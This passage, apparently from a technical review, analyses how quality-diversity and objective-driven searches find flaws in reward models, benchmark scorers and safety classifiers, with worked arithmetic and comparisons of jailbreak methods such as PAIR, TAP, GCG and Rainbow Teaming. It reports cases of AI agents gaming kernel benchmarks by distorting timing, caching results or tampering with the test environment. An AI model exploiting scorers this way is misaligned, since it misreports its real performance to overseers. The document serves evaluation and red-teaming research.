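Reinforcement learning has also found a scoring error in KernelBench, without an evolutionary archive. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model in training learned to distort the timing by running work in additional streams (separate queues of operations). This produced an apparent 18-fold speedup with no change in real performance. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports the same type of error among AI agents that optimise kernels on a different benchmark. Other kernels there stored results between runs or tampered with the test environment. The benchmark's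 scoring program now monitors the number of active threads and checks that a kernel has produced its output. These cases show that a strong optimiser can find such errors without an archive, but not whether it would have found the AI CUDA Engineer's memory exploit as quickly.

The logic puzzle gives a little evidence about how a search reaches an exploit. The wordings that Georgiev and colleagues list earned $83, $93, $94, $96, $98, $103 and $110. If each was developed from the one before, a search that kept only the best program could have followed the same path. But they list only some of the wordings, so the search may also have used low-scoring stepping stones.

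Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the value of an archive in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, but for a different purpose. Their system repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI coding agent and stores every version of the agent that can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on one coding benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. A version of the system without an archive did worse, but it always modified the latest agent, even if an earlier one had scored higher, so the comparison was not a fair test of objective-driven search. It also measured benchmark performance, not how many scoring errors each system exploited.

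The published accounts of the AI CUDA Engineer and the work by Georgiev and colleagues don't compare how soon searches with and without an archive find a scoring error. These searches all aimed to raise a score, so the known cases over-represent errors that such searches can reach. People are more likely to notice an impossible result than a modest false gain, so they may have missed many smaller errors.

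KernelBench would suit a direct comparison of the same language model with and without an archive. Researchers could run both versions against the original scoring program and use a corrected one to confirm each exploit. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies five agent configurations in a similar way, holding back separate tasks to check whether a higher score reflects a real improvement.

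## How long a narrow flaw takes to find

The known cases of exploited scoring programs don't show which kind of search would have found an error sooner. A tester can work out what that depends on with simple arithmetic, but rarely knows all the quantities in advance.

### Independent sampling

The plainest search draws outputs independently and checks each one. If each draw hits the flaw with probability p, the first hit takes 1/p draws on average. The chance of missing the flaw in all of N draws is

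(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN).

If each independent draw has a small probability p of hitting the flaw, finding it takes 1/p draws on average. After that many draws, the chance of having missed it is still about 37%. A tester who wants to reduce that chance to 5% needs about 3/p draws, three times the average.

Finding every flaw takes longer still. If an evaluator has ten separate flaws, each with the same small probability p of turning up on a given draw, the first turns up after about 0.1/p draws on average and the last after about 2.9/p. Someone who has to repair all ten therefore needs about 29 times as many draws as someone looking for a single example.

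### Aiming equally at every cell

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ordinary sampling reaches a certain cell once in 1,000 draws, and a flaw fills 1% of that cell. Then p, the chance that a draw hits the flaw, is 1 in 100,000, and sampling takes 100,000 draws on average. If a search can target each of the 100 cells in its archive equally often, 1 in 100 candidates lands in the right cell and 1% of those hit the flaw, so it needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 candidates on average.

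Now suppose ordinary sampling reaches the cell once in 10 draws. Sampling needs only 1,000 draws, while the archive still needs 10,000 because 99% of its draws go to other cells.

In general, let c be the share of ordinary samples that fall in the cell, q the share of the cell that the flaw fills, and M the number of cells. Sampling takes 1/(c × q) evaluations and the archive takes M/q, so the archive is faster by a factor of

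1/(M × c).

This factor is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. It doesn't depend on q, so a flaw's narrowness within its cell slows both methods equally. The archive finds a flaw faster only when the flaw's cell is rarer than average. Since the frequencies of all cells add up to 1, a speedup in some cells always comes with a slowdown in others.

Whether equal aiming finds flaws faster on average depends on where flaws are likely to be. Suppose two cells receive 90% and 10% of ordinary samples. If a flaw is equally likely to be in either cell, sampling takes (1/0.9 + 1/0.1)/2 = 5.6 units of 1/q on average, and equal aiming takes 2. If the flaw has a 90% chance of being in the common cell, both methods take 2, and a compromise that gives the common cell three-quarters of the attempts takes 1.6. Equal aiming makes sense for a tester who suspects that flaws are over-represented in rare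 cells. That seems plausible for reward models and safety classifiers, because developers see more of the common outputs and have more chances to fix errors there.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Every attempt lands in the cell it aims at. If a rewriting model succeeds only four times in five, the archive needs 12,500 evaluations instead of 10,000.
- Candidates aimed at a cell hit the flaw as often as ordinary samples from that cell do. Small variations on one elite may hit it much less often.
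- The flaw lies in one cell. If it filled 1% of every cell, both methods would need 100 evaluations.
- Evaluations take equal effort. A pass of Rainbow Teaming takes seven model calls, while writing, answering and judging a fresh prompt takes three, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about fourfold.

The calculation also makes no use of stored candidates, so writing fresh ones for each cell in turn would do just as well.

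MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from the filled cells, but mutation determines where their offspring land, so it tries some cells more often than others. According to *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025), a MAP-Elites grid limits the search when the achievable descriptors form a complicated shape, have gaps between them, have no bounds or span many dimensions. Features of text could easily meet several of these conditions.

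### Climbing with restarts

Objective-driven search can follow the score uphill, stop when it gets stuck and start again somewhere else. If each climb takes T evaluations and ends in the flaw with probability b (the flaw's reach), the search needs about T/b evaluations to find the flaw.

If each climb takes 200 evaluations, a reach of 0.05 gives a total of 4,000 and a reach of 0.005 gives 40,000. The table compares these with the earlier figures.

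| Method | Evaluations needed | Cell reached once in 1,000 draws | Cell reached once in 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 1/(c × q) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal aim at 100 cells | M/q | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Climbs, reach 0.05 | T/b | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Climbs, reach 0.005 | T/b | 40,000 | 40,000 |

In this example, climbing beats equal aiming if the reach exceeds 0.02. The reach may be lower for a flaw in a rare cell, because climbs usually start from ordinary outputs.

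A tester who doesn't know the reach can alternate between the two methods. The expected time is then at most twice that of the faster method, or 8,000 evaluations with a reach of 0.05 and 20,000 with a reach of 0.005.

### What stepping stones add

An archive can find a flaw faster than equal aiming when the flaw requires several features at once. The reward model in the earlier example overrates answers with thanks at both the beginning and the end, but gives no extra reward for thanks in only one place. If a fresh answer has a 1 in 100 chance of containing each kind of thanks, independently, sampling takes 10,000 draws on average to find an answer with both.

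If the archive sorts answers by how many expressions of thanks they contain, it can store an answer with only one. Finding such an answer takes about 50 evaluations, since either kind of thanks will do. The search then has to pick this answer as a parent, which has a chance of 1/M when M cells are filled, and add the missing thanks, which has a chance of 1/100. With 10 filled cells, this second step takes 1,000 evaluations, for a total of 1,050. With 100 filled cells, it takes 10,000, and the search no longer has an advantage over sampling.

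The archive is again faster than sampling if the flaw needs three such features. Sampling takes a million draws, while the archive of 100 cells needs about 33 + 5,000 + 10,000, or roughly 15,000 evaluations. Each further feature multiplies the number of draws by 100 but adds at most 10,000 evaluations to the archive's total. These estimates hold only if the archive counts expressions of thanks.

### Theorems about stepping stones

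Runtime theorems prove the same point by bounding the average number of evaluations an algorithm needs as the problem grows. A polynomial bound grows as a fixed power of the problem size, while exponential time soon becomes impractical.

Qian and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that keeps as many candidates as the archive has cells, but replaces the worst candidate in the whole population whenever a new one scores higher. Candidates are strings of n zeros and ones, and both algorithms mutate a string by flipping each bit with probability 1/n.

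One of the problems is maximum coverage, where the goal is to pick at most k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. MAP-Elites reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage on every such problem, in an average time that grows no faster than n²(log n + k). On one family of problems, the competing algorithm needs exponential time on average to get much beyond 50%.

A small member of that family has two groups of points, 11 in one and 19 in the other, with a line from every point in one group to every point in the other. Picking a point covers all its lines, at most 11 points can be picked, and the score is the number of lines covered. Picking the whole smaller group covers all 209 lines, while picking 11 points from the larger group covers only 121. Exchanging one, two or three of those 11 for points in the smaller group gives 119, 119 and 121 lines, so the score improves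 only after four exchanges. A population full of these selections therefore has to wait for a mutation that makes at least four exchanges at once, which happens about once in 13 million mutations.

MAP-Elites avoids the wait by keeping one cell for each number of points picked. The cell for a single point keeps one from the smaller group, because it covers 19 lines and a point from the larger group covers only 11. Adding a second point from the smaller group gives the best selection of two, and so on up to 11 points. The best selections of one to six points cover between 19 and 114 lines, so a population in which every member covers 121 would discard them. By the steps in the proof by Qian and colleagues, MAP-Elites takes at most about 38,000 evaluations on average to pass 63% in this example.

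The exponential average may not describe a typical run, because a few extremely long runs can dominate an average. The proof gets its lower bound by multiplying the time needed to escape the trap by the tiny chance of falling into it in one particular way. With groups in these proportions, that bound stays below one evaluation until there are more than 200 million points. The true average may be much higher, but the proof doesn't show that a typical run on a smaller problem gets stuck.

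Restarts would probably solve this example quickly. About 98% of random selections of 11 points include at least two from the smaller group, and from there each exchange that adds another point from that group raises the score. So a climber that makes one exchange at a time would nearly always succeed on its first attempt.

The paper's other problem is set cover, where the goal is to cover every element with sets of the lowest total weight. In the difficult example, one set covers every element and has weight 2ⁿ, while each of the other n − 1 sets covers one element and has weight 1. The best solution is to take all the light sets. A population containing only copies of the heavy set can improve only by flipping every bit at once, which takes nⁿ mutations on average. MAP-Elites has a cell for each number of covered elements, so it can add light sets one by one.

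Restarts help here too, though less. A climber with a single candidate starts without the expensive set half the time. It then has a chance of about 2/n of adding every missing cheap set before the expensive one, which gives the best answer. With n = 30, roughly one climb in 30 succeeds. The theorems prove a large advantage over one uninterrupted run, but in both examples a simple climber with restarts would also avoid exponential time.

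### The time needed to fill the cells

MAP-Elites has to reach a cell before it can improve anything there. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) bounds the time it takes to fill every cell when the descriptor is the number of ones in a string of n bits. With one cell per number, the average time grows no faster than n² log n. This holds even if the score is misleading, because an empty cell accepts any candidate that belongs in it.

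The task takes much longer with wider cells, even though there are fewer of them. The bound below is for 99-bit strings, with an average of one flip per mutation.

| Numbers of ones per cell | Cells | Bound on the average time to fill all cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 280,000 evaluations |
| 2 | 50 | about 1.6 million |
| 4 | 25 | about 400 million |

This is because an elite may lie at the far edge of its cell. If the score is the number of ones, the elite of a four-wide cell tends to have the most ones the cell allows, so reaching the next cell down takes four flips at once. Bossek and Sudholt show that the bounds for this score are accurate up to a constant factor. A tester who could aim at each of the 100 cells would need 100 candidates to fill them.

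Filling a cell is much easier than finding the best candidate in it. The middle cell contains a large share of all possible strings, and if only one of them scores well, finding it can take exponential time. Bossek and Sudholt also note that some of their guarantees depend on the descriptor matching the problem. When the score depends only on the number of ones, filling the finest cells solves the problem, but their proof fails if someone swaps the meaning of zero and one at some positions.

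Another comparison uses monotone scores, and in it restarts would rarely help the competitor. A score is monotone if changing zeros to ones, without changing any ones to zeros, always raises it. MAP-Elites finds the best string for any monotone score in time that grows no faster than n² log n. On some of these scores, a search with a single candidate and a high enough mutation rate takes exponential time with high probability. The difficulty comes from the large mutations, and avoiding it doesn't require an archive, because a search that flips one bit at a time finds the best string for any monotone score in time that grows no faster than n log n.

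### When one cell helps another

A more recent theorem, from *Theoretical Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms with Quality Diversity* (Dang, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), concerns a task in which every cell matters. MAP-Elites is used to find the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, and each pair has its own cell. The shortest path from A to D may run through C, so once the search has found the shortest path from A to C, it can extend that path to D.

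The proof shows how much a broad archive can slow the search for one particular answer. Suppose there are 100 towns with at most four roads each, and the shortest route between two of them is 20 roads long. To extend the route by one road, the search has to pick the right parent from up to 9,900 cells and then add only the correct road. The bound is about 217,000 evaluations per road, or 4.3 million for the whole route. An archive limited to routes from the first town would have only 99 cells, which would reduce the bound for the whole route to about 43,000 evaluations.

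Combining stored solutions can shorten the search. Joining two stored paths end to end, in addition to mutation, lowers the bound on search time for networks with long paths, and choosing only pairs that fit together can lower it further. In the worst case, the search time grows like n⁴ with mutation alone, compared with at most n³ log n with compatible pairs. Classical algorithms already find shortest paths efficiently, so Dang, Neumann and colleagues don't claim that MAP-Elites is the best way to find them.

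For evaluator flaws, this benefit depends on whether two tricks work better together than apart. If padding and false confidence each raise a reward and their effects add up, an archive can combine them in the same way. If each works just as well alone, or they interfere with each other, maintaining the other cells mostly slows the search for a particular flaw.

### Novelty search as uniform sampling

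Novelty search has no score to follow, so its speed depends on how it spreads over possible behaviours. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search*, proposed that in the long run the search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This would be useful because a tester usually can't sample behaviours directly. For example, most random settings of a robot's controller may lead to the same few behaviours.

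If the hypothesis holds, novelty search eventually samples the behaviour space evenly, as the earlier calculation assumed. Finding a flaw that fills 1% of a region covering 1% of that space would then take about 10,000 evaluations after the search has spread out.

In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) argue that sampling behaviours uniformly is the best strategy when nothing indicates where a solution lies. They add that the behaviours have to be relevant to the task. A maze robot's final orientation would be irrelevant, since the robot can face every direction without going anywhere.

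They also ran three simulated tasks, including the hard maze, and generated thousands of extra offspring from the candidates that novelty search had kept. These offspring reached a large part of the possible outcomes and spread fairly evenly over them, even late in the search. This fits the hypothesis, but the evenness measure counts only the cells that some offspring reached, so a flaw in a region that the search never reaches would not affect it.

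In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) object that a search with a memory should do better than random sampling. The objection is reasonable, because uniform random draws keep returning to places already visited. Filling 100 equally likely cells takes about 519 random draws on average, compared with 100 if every draw lands in an empty cell. But they describe the hypothesis they dispute as a claim about the parameter space, which a tester can sample directly, whereas the original hypothesis was about behaviours, which are harder to control.

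Their own examples also show that memory alone isn't enough. They built an archive of 16-bit strings in which any two entries had to differ by a minimum amount. The last few entries were so hard to find by mutation that checking all the remaining possibilities was more efficient. The problem was worse in high dimensions. In six dimensions, an archive grown through random changes reached a packing density of 0.005, compared with 0.039 for a plain rectangular lattice and 0.37 for the best possible arrangement.

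### Flaws that give no hints

All these methods save time by using some regularity. Hill climbing needs a score that rises near the flaw, and an archive needs features that separate useful candidates from the rest. If the score is flat everywhere outside the flaw and no feature is related to it, each failed attempt rules out only the candidate that was tried.

Suppose an evaluator fails only on texts with one exact combination of 20 yes-or-no properties. If all 1,048,576 combinations are equally likely to be the right one, a search that never repeats a combination needs about 524,000 evaluations on average, regardless of the order. Independent sampling needs about twice as many because it sometimes repeats combinations. Pressure for diversity can therefore help only by avoiding repeats, which at most halves the average number of evaluations.

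A tester can do better than this only with more information. A feature that records partial matches would break the problem into easier steps, as in the example with the thanks. Access to the evaluator's weights or training data might also reveal where to look. Without such information, the best search is the one that tests the most distinct candidates in a given amount of computing time.

### Splitting the score

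Another reply to the case for archives is that a search can keep useful low-scoring candidates without measuring diversity. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) split one score into several and select candidates that do well on different parts. They use lexicase selection, which puts the partial scores in a random order each time it chooses a parent. It keeps the candidates that are best on the first score, then the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate remains or the scores run out.

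They tested this on the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit every square exactly once. The full score is the number of squares visited before the knight breaks a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may look nothing like a complete one. Splitting the board into quarters gives four partial scores of up to 16 each. The following scores are invented.

| Tour | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
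|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 38 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

A search by total score favors A. Lexicase selection picks B whenever quarter 2 comes first, so B can have offspring even though its total is the lowest. The method can therefore preserve stepping stones without an archive to guide the search.

Splitting the board into 16 or 64 parts produced longer tours than MAP-Elites did with the same number of evaluations. A similar split also found the best solution sooner in a deceptive maze. Boldi and colleagues report that quality-diversity methods generally explored better on tasks without deception, where the aim was to cover many behaviours well.

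The result is evidence against the need for an archive, but not against diversity, since lexicase selection also keeps a varied population. Lexicase selection also depends on someone choosing a useful split, as MAP-Elites depends on its features. For the knight's tour, the MAP-Elites archive sorted tours only by their final square, so very different tours competed whenever they ended on the same square. Better features might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

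Some evaluators already produce several scores, which a search could treat as separate objectives. A process reward model scores each step of an answer, and Munshi and colleagues had ten harm scores but used only the highest. For an outcome reward model that returns a single number, a tester would have to get partial scores another way, for instance by scoring the same answer to several versions of a question.

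## What experiments with equal budgets show

Instead of calculating search times, researchers can run different searches on the same budget and compare what they find.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each search should send the same number of queries to the system under test, start from the same candidates and alter them with the same program or language model. If one search uses a better rewriting model, its better results may be due entirely to that model rather than to its archive. The budget should also include calls to judges and rewriting models, since these can outnumber the queries to the system under test.

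Comparing the searches also requires counting their results in the same way. A method without an archive still produces candidates that fall into many different cells, and these have to be sorted before they can be counted. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) looked for situations in which an assistive robot fails, and sorted everything the other searches had tried into the grid that MAP-Elites used.

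Comparing how quickly methods find flaws requires recording the evaluation at which each flaw first appeared. Runs that never find the flaw should be included and counted as taking at least the whole budget. For example, objective-driven search solved the hard maze in only 3 of 40 runs, so averaging only the solved runs would compare its three best runs with nearly all of novelty search's runs.

Discovery times also vary widely. With independent sampling, their standard deviation is about as large as their mean. Five runs per method can therefore detect a difference in speed at the 5% significance level only if the average times differ by a factor of about 3.7 or more. With 40 runs per method, a factor of about 1.6 is enough.

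Each run has to last long enough for the hard cases to come up. For this reason, *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) ran two versions of a game-testing program, one with a reward for novelty and one without, for ten hours each and recorded how test coverage grew.

### Why enumeration did well on 25 cells

Shihab and Afrin's comparison is the most relevant because they searched for flaws in an evaluator. With 45 evaluations per solution, random edits found exploits in 12 of the 25 cells (48%), as did trying every cell. MAP-Elites found them in 10 (40%) and objective-driven search in 3 (12%). A cell counts if the method found an exploit there for any problem.

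Shihab and Afrin drew no conclusion about severity from that comparison because they had calculated it differently for different methods. They then repeated the test on 54 problems and measured severity the same way for every method, as the largest exploit gain found on each problem, averaged over the problems.

| Search | Cells with an exploit | Average largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell in turn | 48% | 0.024 |
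| Random edits | 40% | 0.022 |
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 0.021 |
| Objective-driven | 18% | 0.009 |

Random edits no longer beat MAP-Elites, which suggests that the earlier two-cell difference was partly due to chance. Trying every cell still did best on both measures.

The small grid explains this. Forty-five evaluations are enough to visit all 25 cells, but MAP-Elites reached only about 18 of them per solution. Its repeat visits to filled cells probably helped little, since two edits of the same type and size are likely to be similar.

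A larger grid doesn't by itself change the result. Shihab and Afrin also ran MAP-Elites on an artificial grid of 576 cells, each with a fixed severity. The next table compares MAP-Elites' coverage with what evaluating random cells would achieve, calculated with the earlier formula for grid size and budget.

| Evaluations | MAP-Elites | Random cells (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 29% |
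| 500 | 55% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

MAP-Elites covered the grid about as fast as random placement, and trying every cell in turn would have taken 576 evaluations. The severities did not influence the search, because MAP-Elites ignores scores when it picks parents and no cell had a second candidate that could replace the first.

In this run, MAP-Elites reached the most severe cell between evaluations 200 and 500, while trying the cells in random order would take 288 evaluations on average. Severity rose smoothly toward its peaks, so a hill-climbing search might have been much faster, but Shihab and Afrin did not run one on this grid.

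On the real reward model, objective-driven search did worst even at finding large gains, the only thing it optimizes for. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes one common cause, a local peak that attracts the search from a large area. Another possible cause is that exploit gain is defined as zero for every edit that fails to raise the score. If most edits tie at zero, the search has no basis for choosing among them. Using the actual change in score, including decreases, would distinguish them.

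### Failing cells on a grid of 625

Munshi and colleagues gave MAP-Elites and four other methods 15,000 queries each. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's answers. TAP explores a tree of such rewrites and drops the weaker branches. GCG uses the target's gradients to find a string of tokens to append to a request. The fourth method samples prompts at random.

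The table shows how many cells each method filled with a response whose harm score exceeded 0.5. The figure in brackets is the total number of cells it filled, calculated from the reported coverage.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 370 (394) | 146 (227) | 0 (452) |
| PAIR | 291 (384) | 73 (395) | 0 (366) |
| TAP | 255 (261) | 68 (160) | 0 (188) |
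| Random prompts | 30 (33) | 3 (5) | 0 (56) |
| GCG | 173 (45) | 0 (217) | not run |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 74% more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many failures. A tester looking for failures would therefore pick the worse method if they compared the two by visitation coverage.

The GCG result on Llama-3-8B can't be right, because a coverage of 7.20% is 45 of 625 cells, and 45 filled cells cannot include 173 failing ones. One of the numbers may be a mistake, or the 173 may count prompts instead of cells. The other entries are possible, although Munshi and colleagues give the random method's coverage on GPT-5-Mini as 9.01% in one place and 4.96% in another.

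Each method had the same number of queries, but other conditions differed. Half of the MAP-Elites mutations deliberately shifted a prompt along one of the grid's two features, while PAIR and TAP are designed to obtain one requested behaviour, not to fill a grid. MAP-Elites started from 100 prompts and PAIR from 50. GCG used batches of 512 candidates, so if each candidate counts as a query, GCG could run only about 29 steps.

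The random method is also too weak a baseline to show how much the archive contributes. It reached only 33 cells on Llama-3-8B in 15,000 queries, so its prompts must have varied little in indirectness or claimed authority. A more useful control would apply the same six kinds of mutation to prompts drawn from a single pool, without a grid.

MAP-Elites led PAIR by 79 failing cells on Llama-3-8B, but Munshi and colleagues don't report how much the results of this comparison varied between runs. They report that variation for five other models, with 3,000 queries and three runs each. The number of failing cells had a standard deviation of 77 on Mistral Large 3 and 84 on Llama 4 Maverick, but only about 1 on Sonnet 4.6. If results on Llama-3-8B vary as much as they did on Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, chance could account for much of the lead.

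### Whether the judges produced the 0.50 ceiling

All five methods reached the maximum harm score of 1.00 on Llama-3-8B, and random prompts still reached 0.97 on GPT-OSS-20B. A tester who needed only one severe failure would have had no reason to prefer MAP-Elites unless it found one sooner.

On GPT-5-Mini, the highest score was exactly 0.50 for every method tested. Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign of strong alignment, but the scoring may explain the exact number. Two judge models each gave a safe-or-unsafe vote and a confidence for each kind of harm. The published settings include a weight of 0.5 between votes and average probability, which suggests that the score for each kind of harm is

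0.5 × (share of judges voting "unsafe") + 0.5 × (average probability from the judges).

If so, a response that both judges vote safe cannot score above 0.50. The ceiling would then mean only that the judges did not vote "unsafe" with much confidence on any response. GCG's results on GPT-OSS-20B fit this pattern, since they also peaked at exactly 0.50 and included no failing cells.

The average score of 0.47 on GPT-5-Mini is harder to explain, because a plain refusal should score close to zero. The program may have treated a judge's confidence that a response was safe as a probability that it was harmful. An average confidence of 0.94 would then produce a score of 0.47.

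In that case, MAP-Elites would have kept the responses the judges were most certain were harmless, which would have led the search away from failures. The search would still have found no failing cell in 15,000 queries, but that result would be weaker evidence of what a properly guided search could find. Publishing the votes and probabilities separately would show whether the search was misdirected in this way.

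### Rainbow Teaming and PAIR

Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on JailbreakBench, a benchmark that includes 100 harmful requests. They produced 1,000 prompts with Rainbow Teaming, ten per request, and 2,000 with PAIR, using the same rewriting model for both. A prompt counted as successful if a classifier labelled any of four responses harmful. The table also includes a published result for PAIR with Mixtral as the rewriting model instead.

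| Classifier | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR, same rewriting model | PAIR with Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 66 prompts, 41 requests | 14 prompts, 11 requests | not reported |
| JailbreakBench's own | 8 prompts, 7 requests | 1 prompt, 1 request | 4 requests |

The Rainbow Teaming prompts were also more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.51 compared with 0.74.

PAIR seems to have had the larger budget if we count only the 1,000 Rainbow Teaming prompts, but these were kept from a longer search. That search handled 64 prompts per pass. If it ran for 2,000 passes, like the main experiments, it could have tried up to 128,000 prompts, or 1,280 per request. PAIR ran 20 parallel attempts per request, each of which could involve several rewrites. Samvelyan and colleagues give no comparable count of target queries, but acknowledge that their method needs far more computation than simpler attacks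 such as PAIR.

The rewriting model for Rainbow Teaming also received handwritten examples for each attack style. Using the same model for PAIR removed one difference between the methods but may have weakened PAIR, which succeeded on four requests with Mixtral and only one with the shared model. The fairest available comparison is therefore between Rainbow Teaming's seven successes and PAIR's four with Mixtral, out of 100 requests judged by the benchmark's own classifier, and chance could easily produce that difference.

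### Failures of an assistive robot

Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran a better-controlled comparison, though in robotics rather than language. A simulated robot arm guesses from a person's joystick movements which of several bottles they want, and helps them grasp it. A scenario consists of the bottles' positions and five deviations in the person's path. Its score is the time the robot takes to reach the right bottle, capped at ten seconds, so the search looks for slow or failed attempts.

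The experiment compared MAP-Elites with random scenarios and with CMA-ES, a strong objective-driven optimiser. CMA-ES samples around a promising region, adapts the region's size and shape, and in this experiment restarted with a larger population when it got stuck. Each method had 10,000 evaluations and five runs on each of three grids of about 2,500 cells. The table gives coverage and, in brackets, the average time in the filled cells, calculated from the reported QD-scores.

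| Grid | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle distance and user rationality | 22.3% (6.2 s) | 24.8% (7.3 s) | 62.8% (6.4 s) |
| Bottle distance and path deviation | 48.4% (6.4 s) | 38.9% (7.6 s) | 63.0% (7.1 s) |
| The same, with a third bottle | 41.9% (7.2 s) | 34.5% (8.4 s) | 57.4% (7.8 s) |

MAP-Elites filled the most cells on all three grids, and the differences were statistically significant. But CMA-ES found the most severe scenarios per filled cell on each grid. It filled fewer cells, but the robot probably performs badly in a larger share of them.

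Random search covered little of the grid because evenly sampled parameters rarely produce extreme features. The path deviation is the square root of the sum of five squared deviations, where each deviation lies between −5 and 5 centimetres. Most random paths therefore have a path deviation of about 6 centimetres. Only about one in 19,000 has a path deviation below 1 centimetre, so a set of 10,000 random scenarios would include none more than half the time.

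One of the most surprising failures occurred when the user steered almost perfectly. When one bottle stood close behind another, the robot stopped at the nearer bottle instead of the farther one the user wanted. MAP-Elites could approach this corner of the grid in small steps because it kept each scenario that was the first or the worst so far in its cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the failure to the robot's cost function and confirmed that changing the function fixed it.

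The researchers were not trying to find the worst scenario quickly. They say that the most adversarial scenarios, such as a user who constantly pushes the joystick the wrong way, are easy to find and unlikely in practice. The ten-second limit also gives every complete failure the same score, so comparing the worst failure each method found could not have distinguished the methods.

### Tests of applications built on language models

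*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million tests to compare searches with and without pressure for diversity. The tests covered in-car navigation assistants, assistants that control functions such as lights and windows, and chatbots given malicious requests.

Each test begins as a list of features, such as the type of restaurant, the user's tone and the amount of misspelling. A language model turns the list into a request, and an evolutionary search changes and recombines the lists that lead to poor responses. The diversified version adds a second score, the distance from the nearest failure in its archive. It also discards some tests that caused no failure and adds new ones in their place. This removes tests that could have led to failures after further changes, so the experiment measures the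 value of spreading out the search rather than of storing weak candidates.

Trying every combination is impractical. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of eight features with at least five values each, which makes over 390,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, trying them all would take more than 20 days.

Ordinary and diversified guided search both found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all of the 18 configurations. The diversified search found fewer failures than the ordinary one but covered more types of failure on all five systems. The best compromise between number and variety came from drawing several replacement tests at a time and keeping the one farthest from the archive. These results isolate the effect of diversity better than the comparisons with PAIR, because the diversified search extends the ordinary one and uses the same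 features and rewriting method.

### Breadth, peak severity and speed

The evidence is strongest for breadth. Searches with pressure for diversity found more kinds of failure than objective-driven searches in the reward-model, robot and application experiments, even though the objective-driven search for robot failures used restarts. Their advantage over unguided methods depends on whether a tester can build a candidate for each cell directly. Shihab and Afrin's program could do this, and enumeration did better than the diversity search. In the robot experiments, random scenarios seldom had the right features, and MAP-Elites did much better than random search.

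There is little evidence that searching for diversity finds more severe flaws. Harm scores are capped at 1 and robot scenarios at ten seconds, so several methods can reach the limit and tie. Exploit gain has more room to vary, and by that measure MAP-Elites beat objective-driven search but not random edits. MAP-Elites found the highest score in the retina experiment by Mouret and Clune, but those data were preliminary.

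None of these comparisons shows when each method first found a particular flaw. Munshi and colleagues plot progress over 15,000 iterations for MAP-Elites but not for PAIR or TAP. Fontaine and Nikolaidis plot the QD-score of all three methods during the search, but that score rises both when a method fills a new cell and when it finds a worse failure in a cell already filled. Pala and colleagues measured how long two archive searches took to reach a given success rate, but did not compare them with a search that had no archive.

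Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments measured the time to a first solution, and novelty search was faster. But the goal was to find a robot that could solve the maze, not an error in an evaluator.

For a direct test, an experimenter could plant flaws in a reward model by adding a bonus for a rare combination of features. They would vary how rare the combination is and whether partial matches earn anything. Each method would run about 40 times from the same starting answers, with the same rewriting model, until it found the bonus or used up its budget. No judge would have to confirm the flaw, because the experimenter already knows where it is. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to reach than natural ones, so a second test would have to use known natural flaws, such as the padding that raises an average step score.

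## What a filled archive proves and how it is used for repair

An archive lists the flaws a search has found. A tester usually also wants to know how bad the remaining flaws could be, and whether training on the listed ones removes them.

### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

Shihab and Afrin add a third kind of coverage, which counts repaired cells, to visitation coverage and exploit coverage. A cell counts as repaired only if, after training, the tester has a valid upper limit on the worst flaw that remains in it. Training on one example from the cell isn't enough, because other flaws in the cell may survive.

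That upper limit is hard to get, because a search gives only lower limits. Let g(c), the severity of cell c, be the largest exploit gain that any candidate in the cell could have. An elite with a gain of 0.2 shows that g(c) is at least 0.2, but the cell may contain a candidate with a higher gain that the search never tried. A cell where the search found no exploit proves even less, since the search may have made many failed attempts there or none.

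In the PRM audit, the first search found a largest gain of 0.294 over 107 problems. For a later repair experiment, Shihab and Afrin split what appear to be the same problems into two groups and attacked 54 of them again before any repair, with the same budget per problem. The largest gain was then 0.333, so 0.294 was not the worst case.

### What the repaired share bounds

Suppose the tester can establish that no repaired cell has a severity above ε. Let ρ be the share of cells that are repaired, U the worst severity among the other cells before training, and ζ the largest increase that training causes in any of those other cells. Shihab and Afrin prove three bounds for the severities after training:

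worst cell ≤ max(ε, U + ζ),

average over cells ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · (U + ζ),

share of cells with a severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ.

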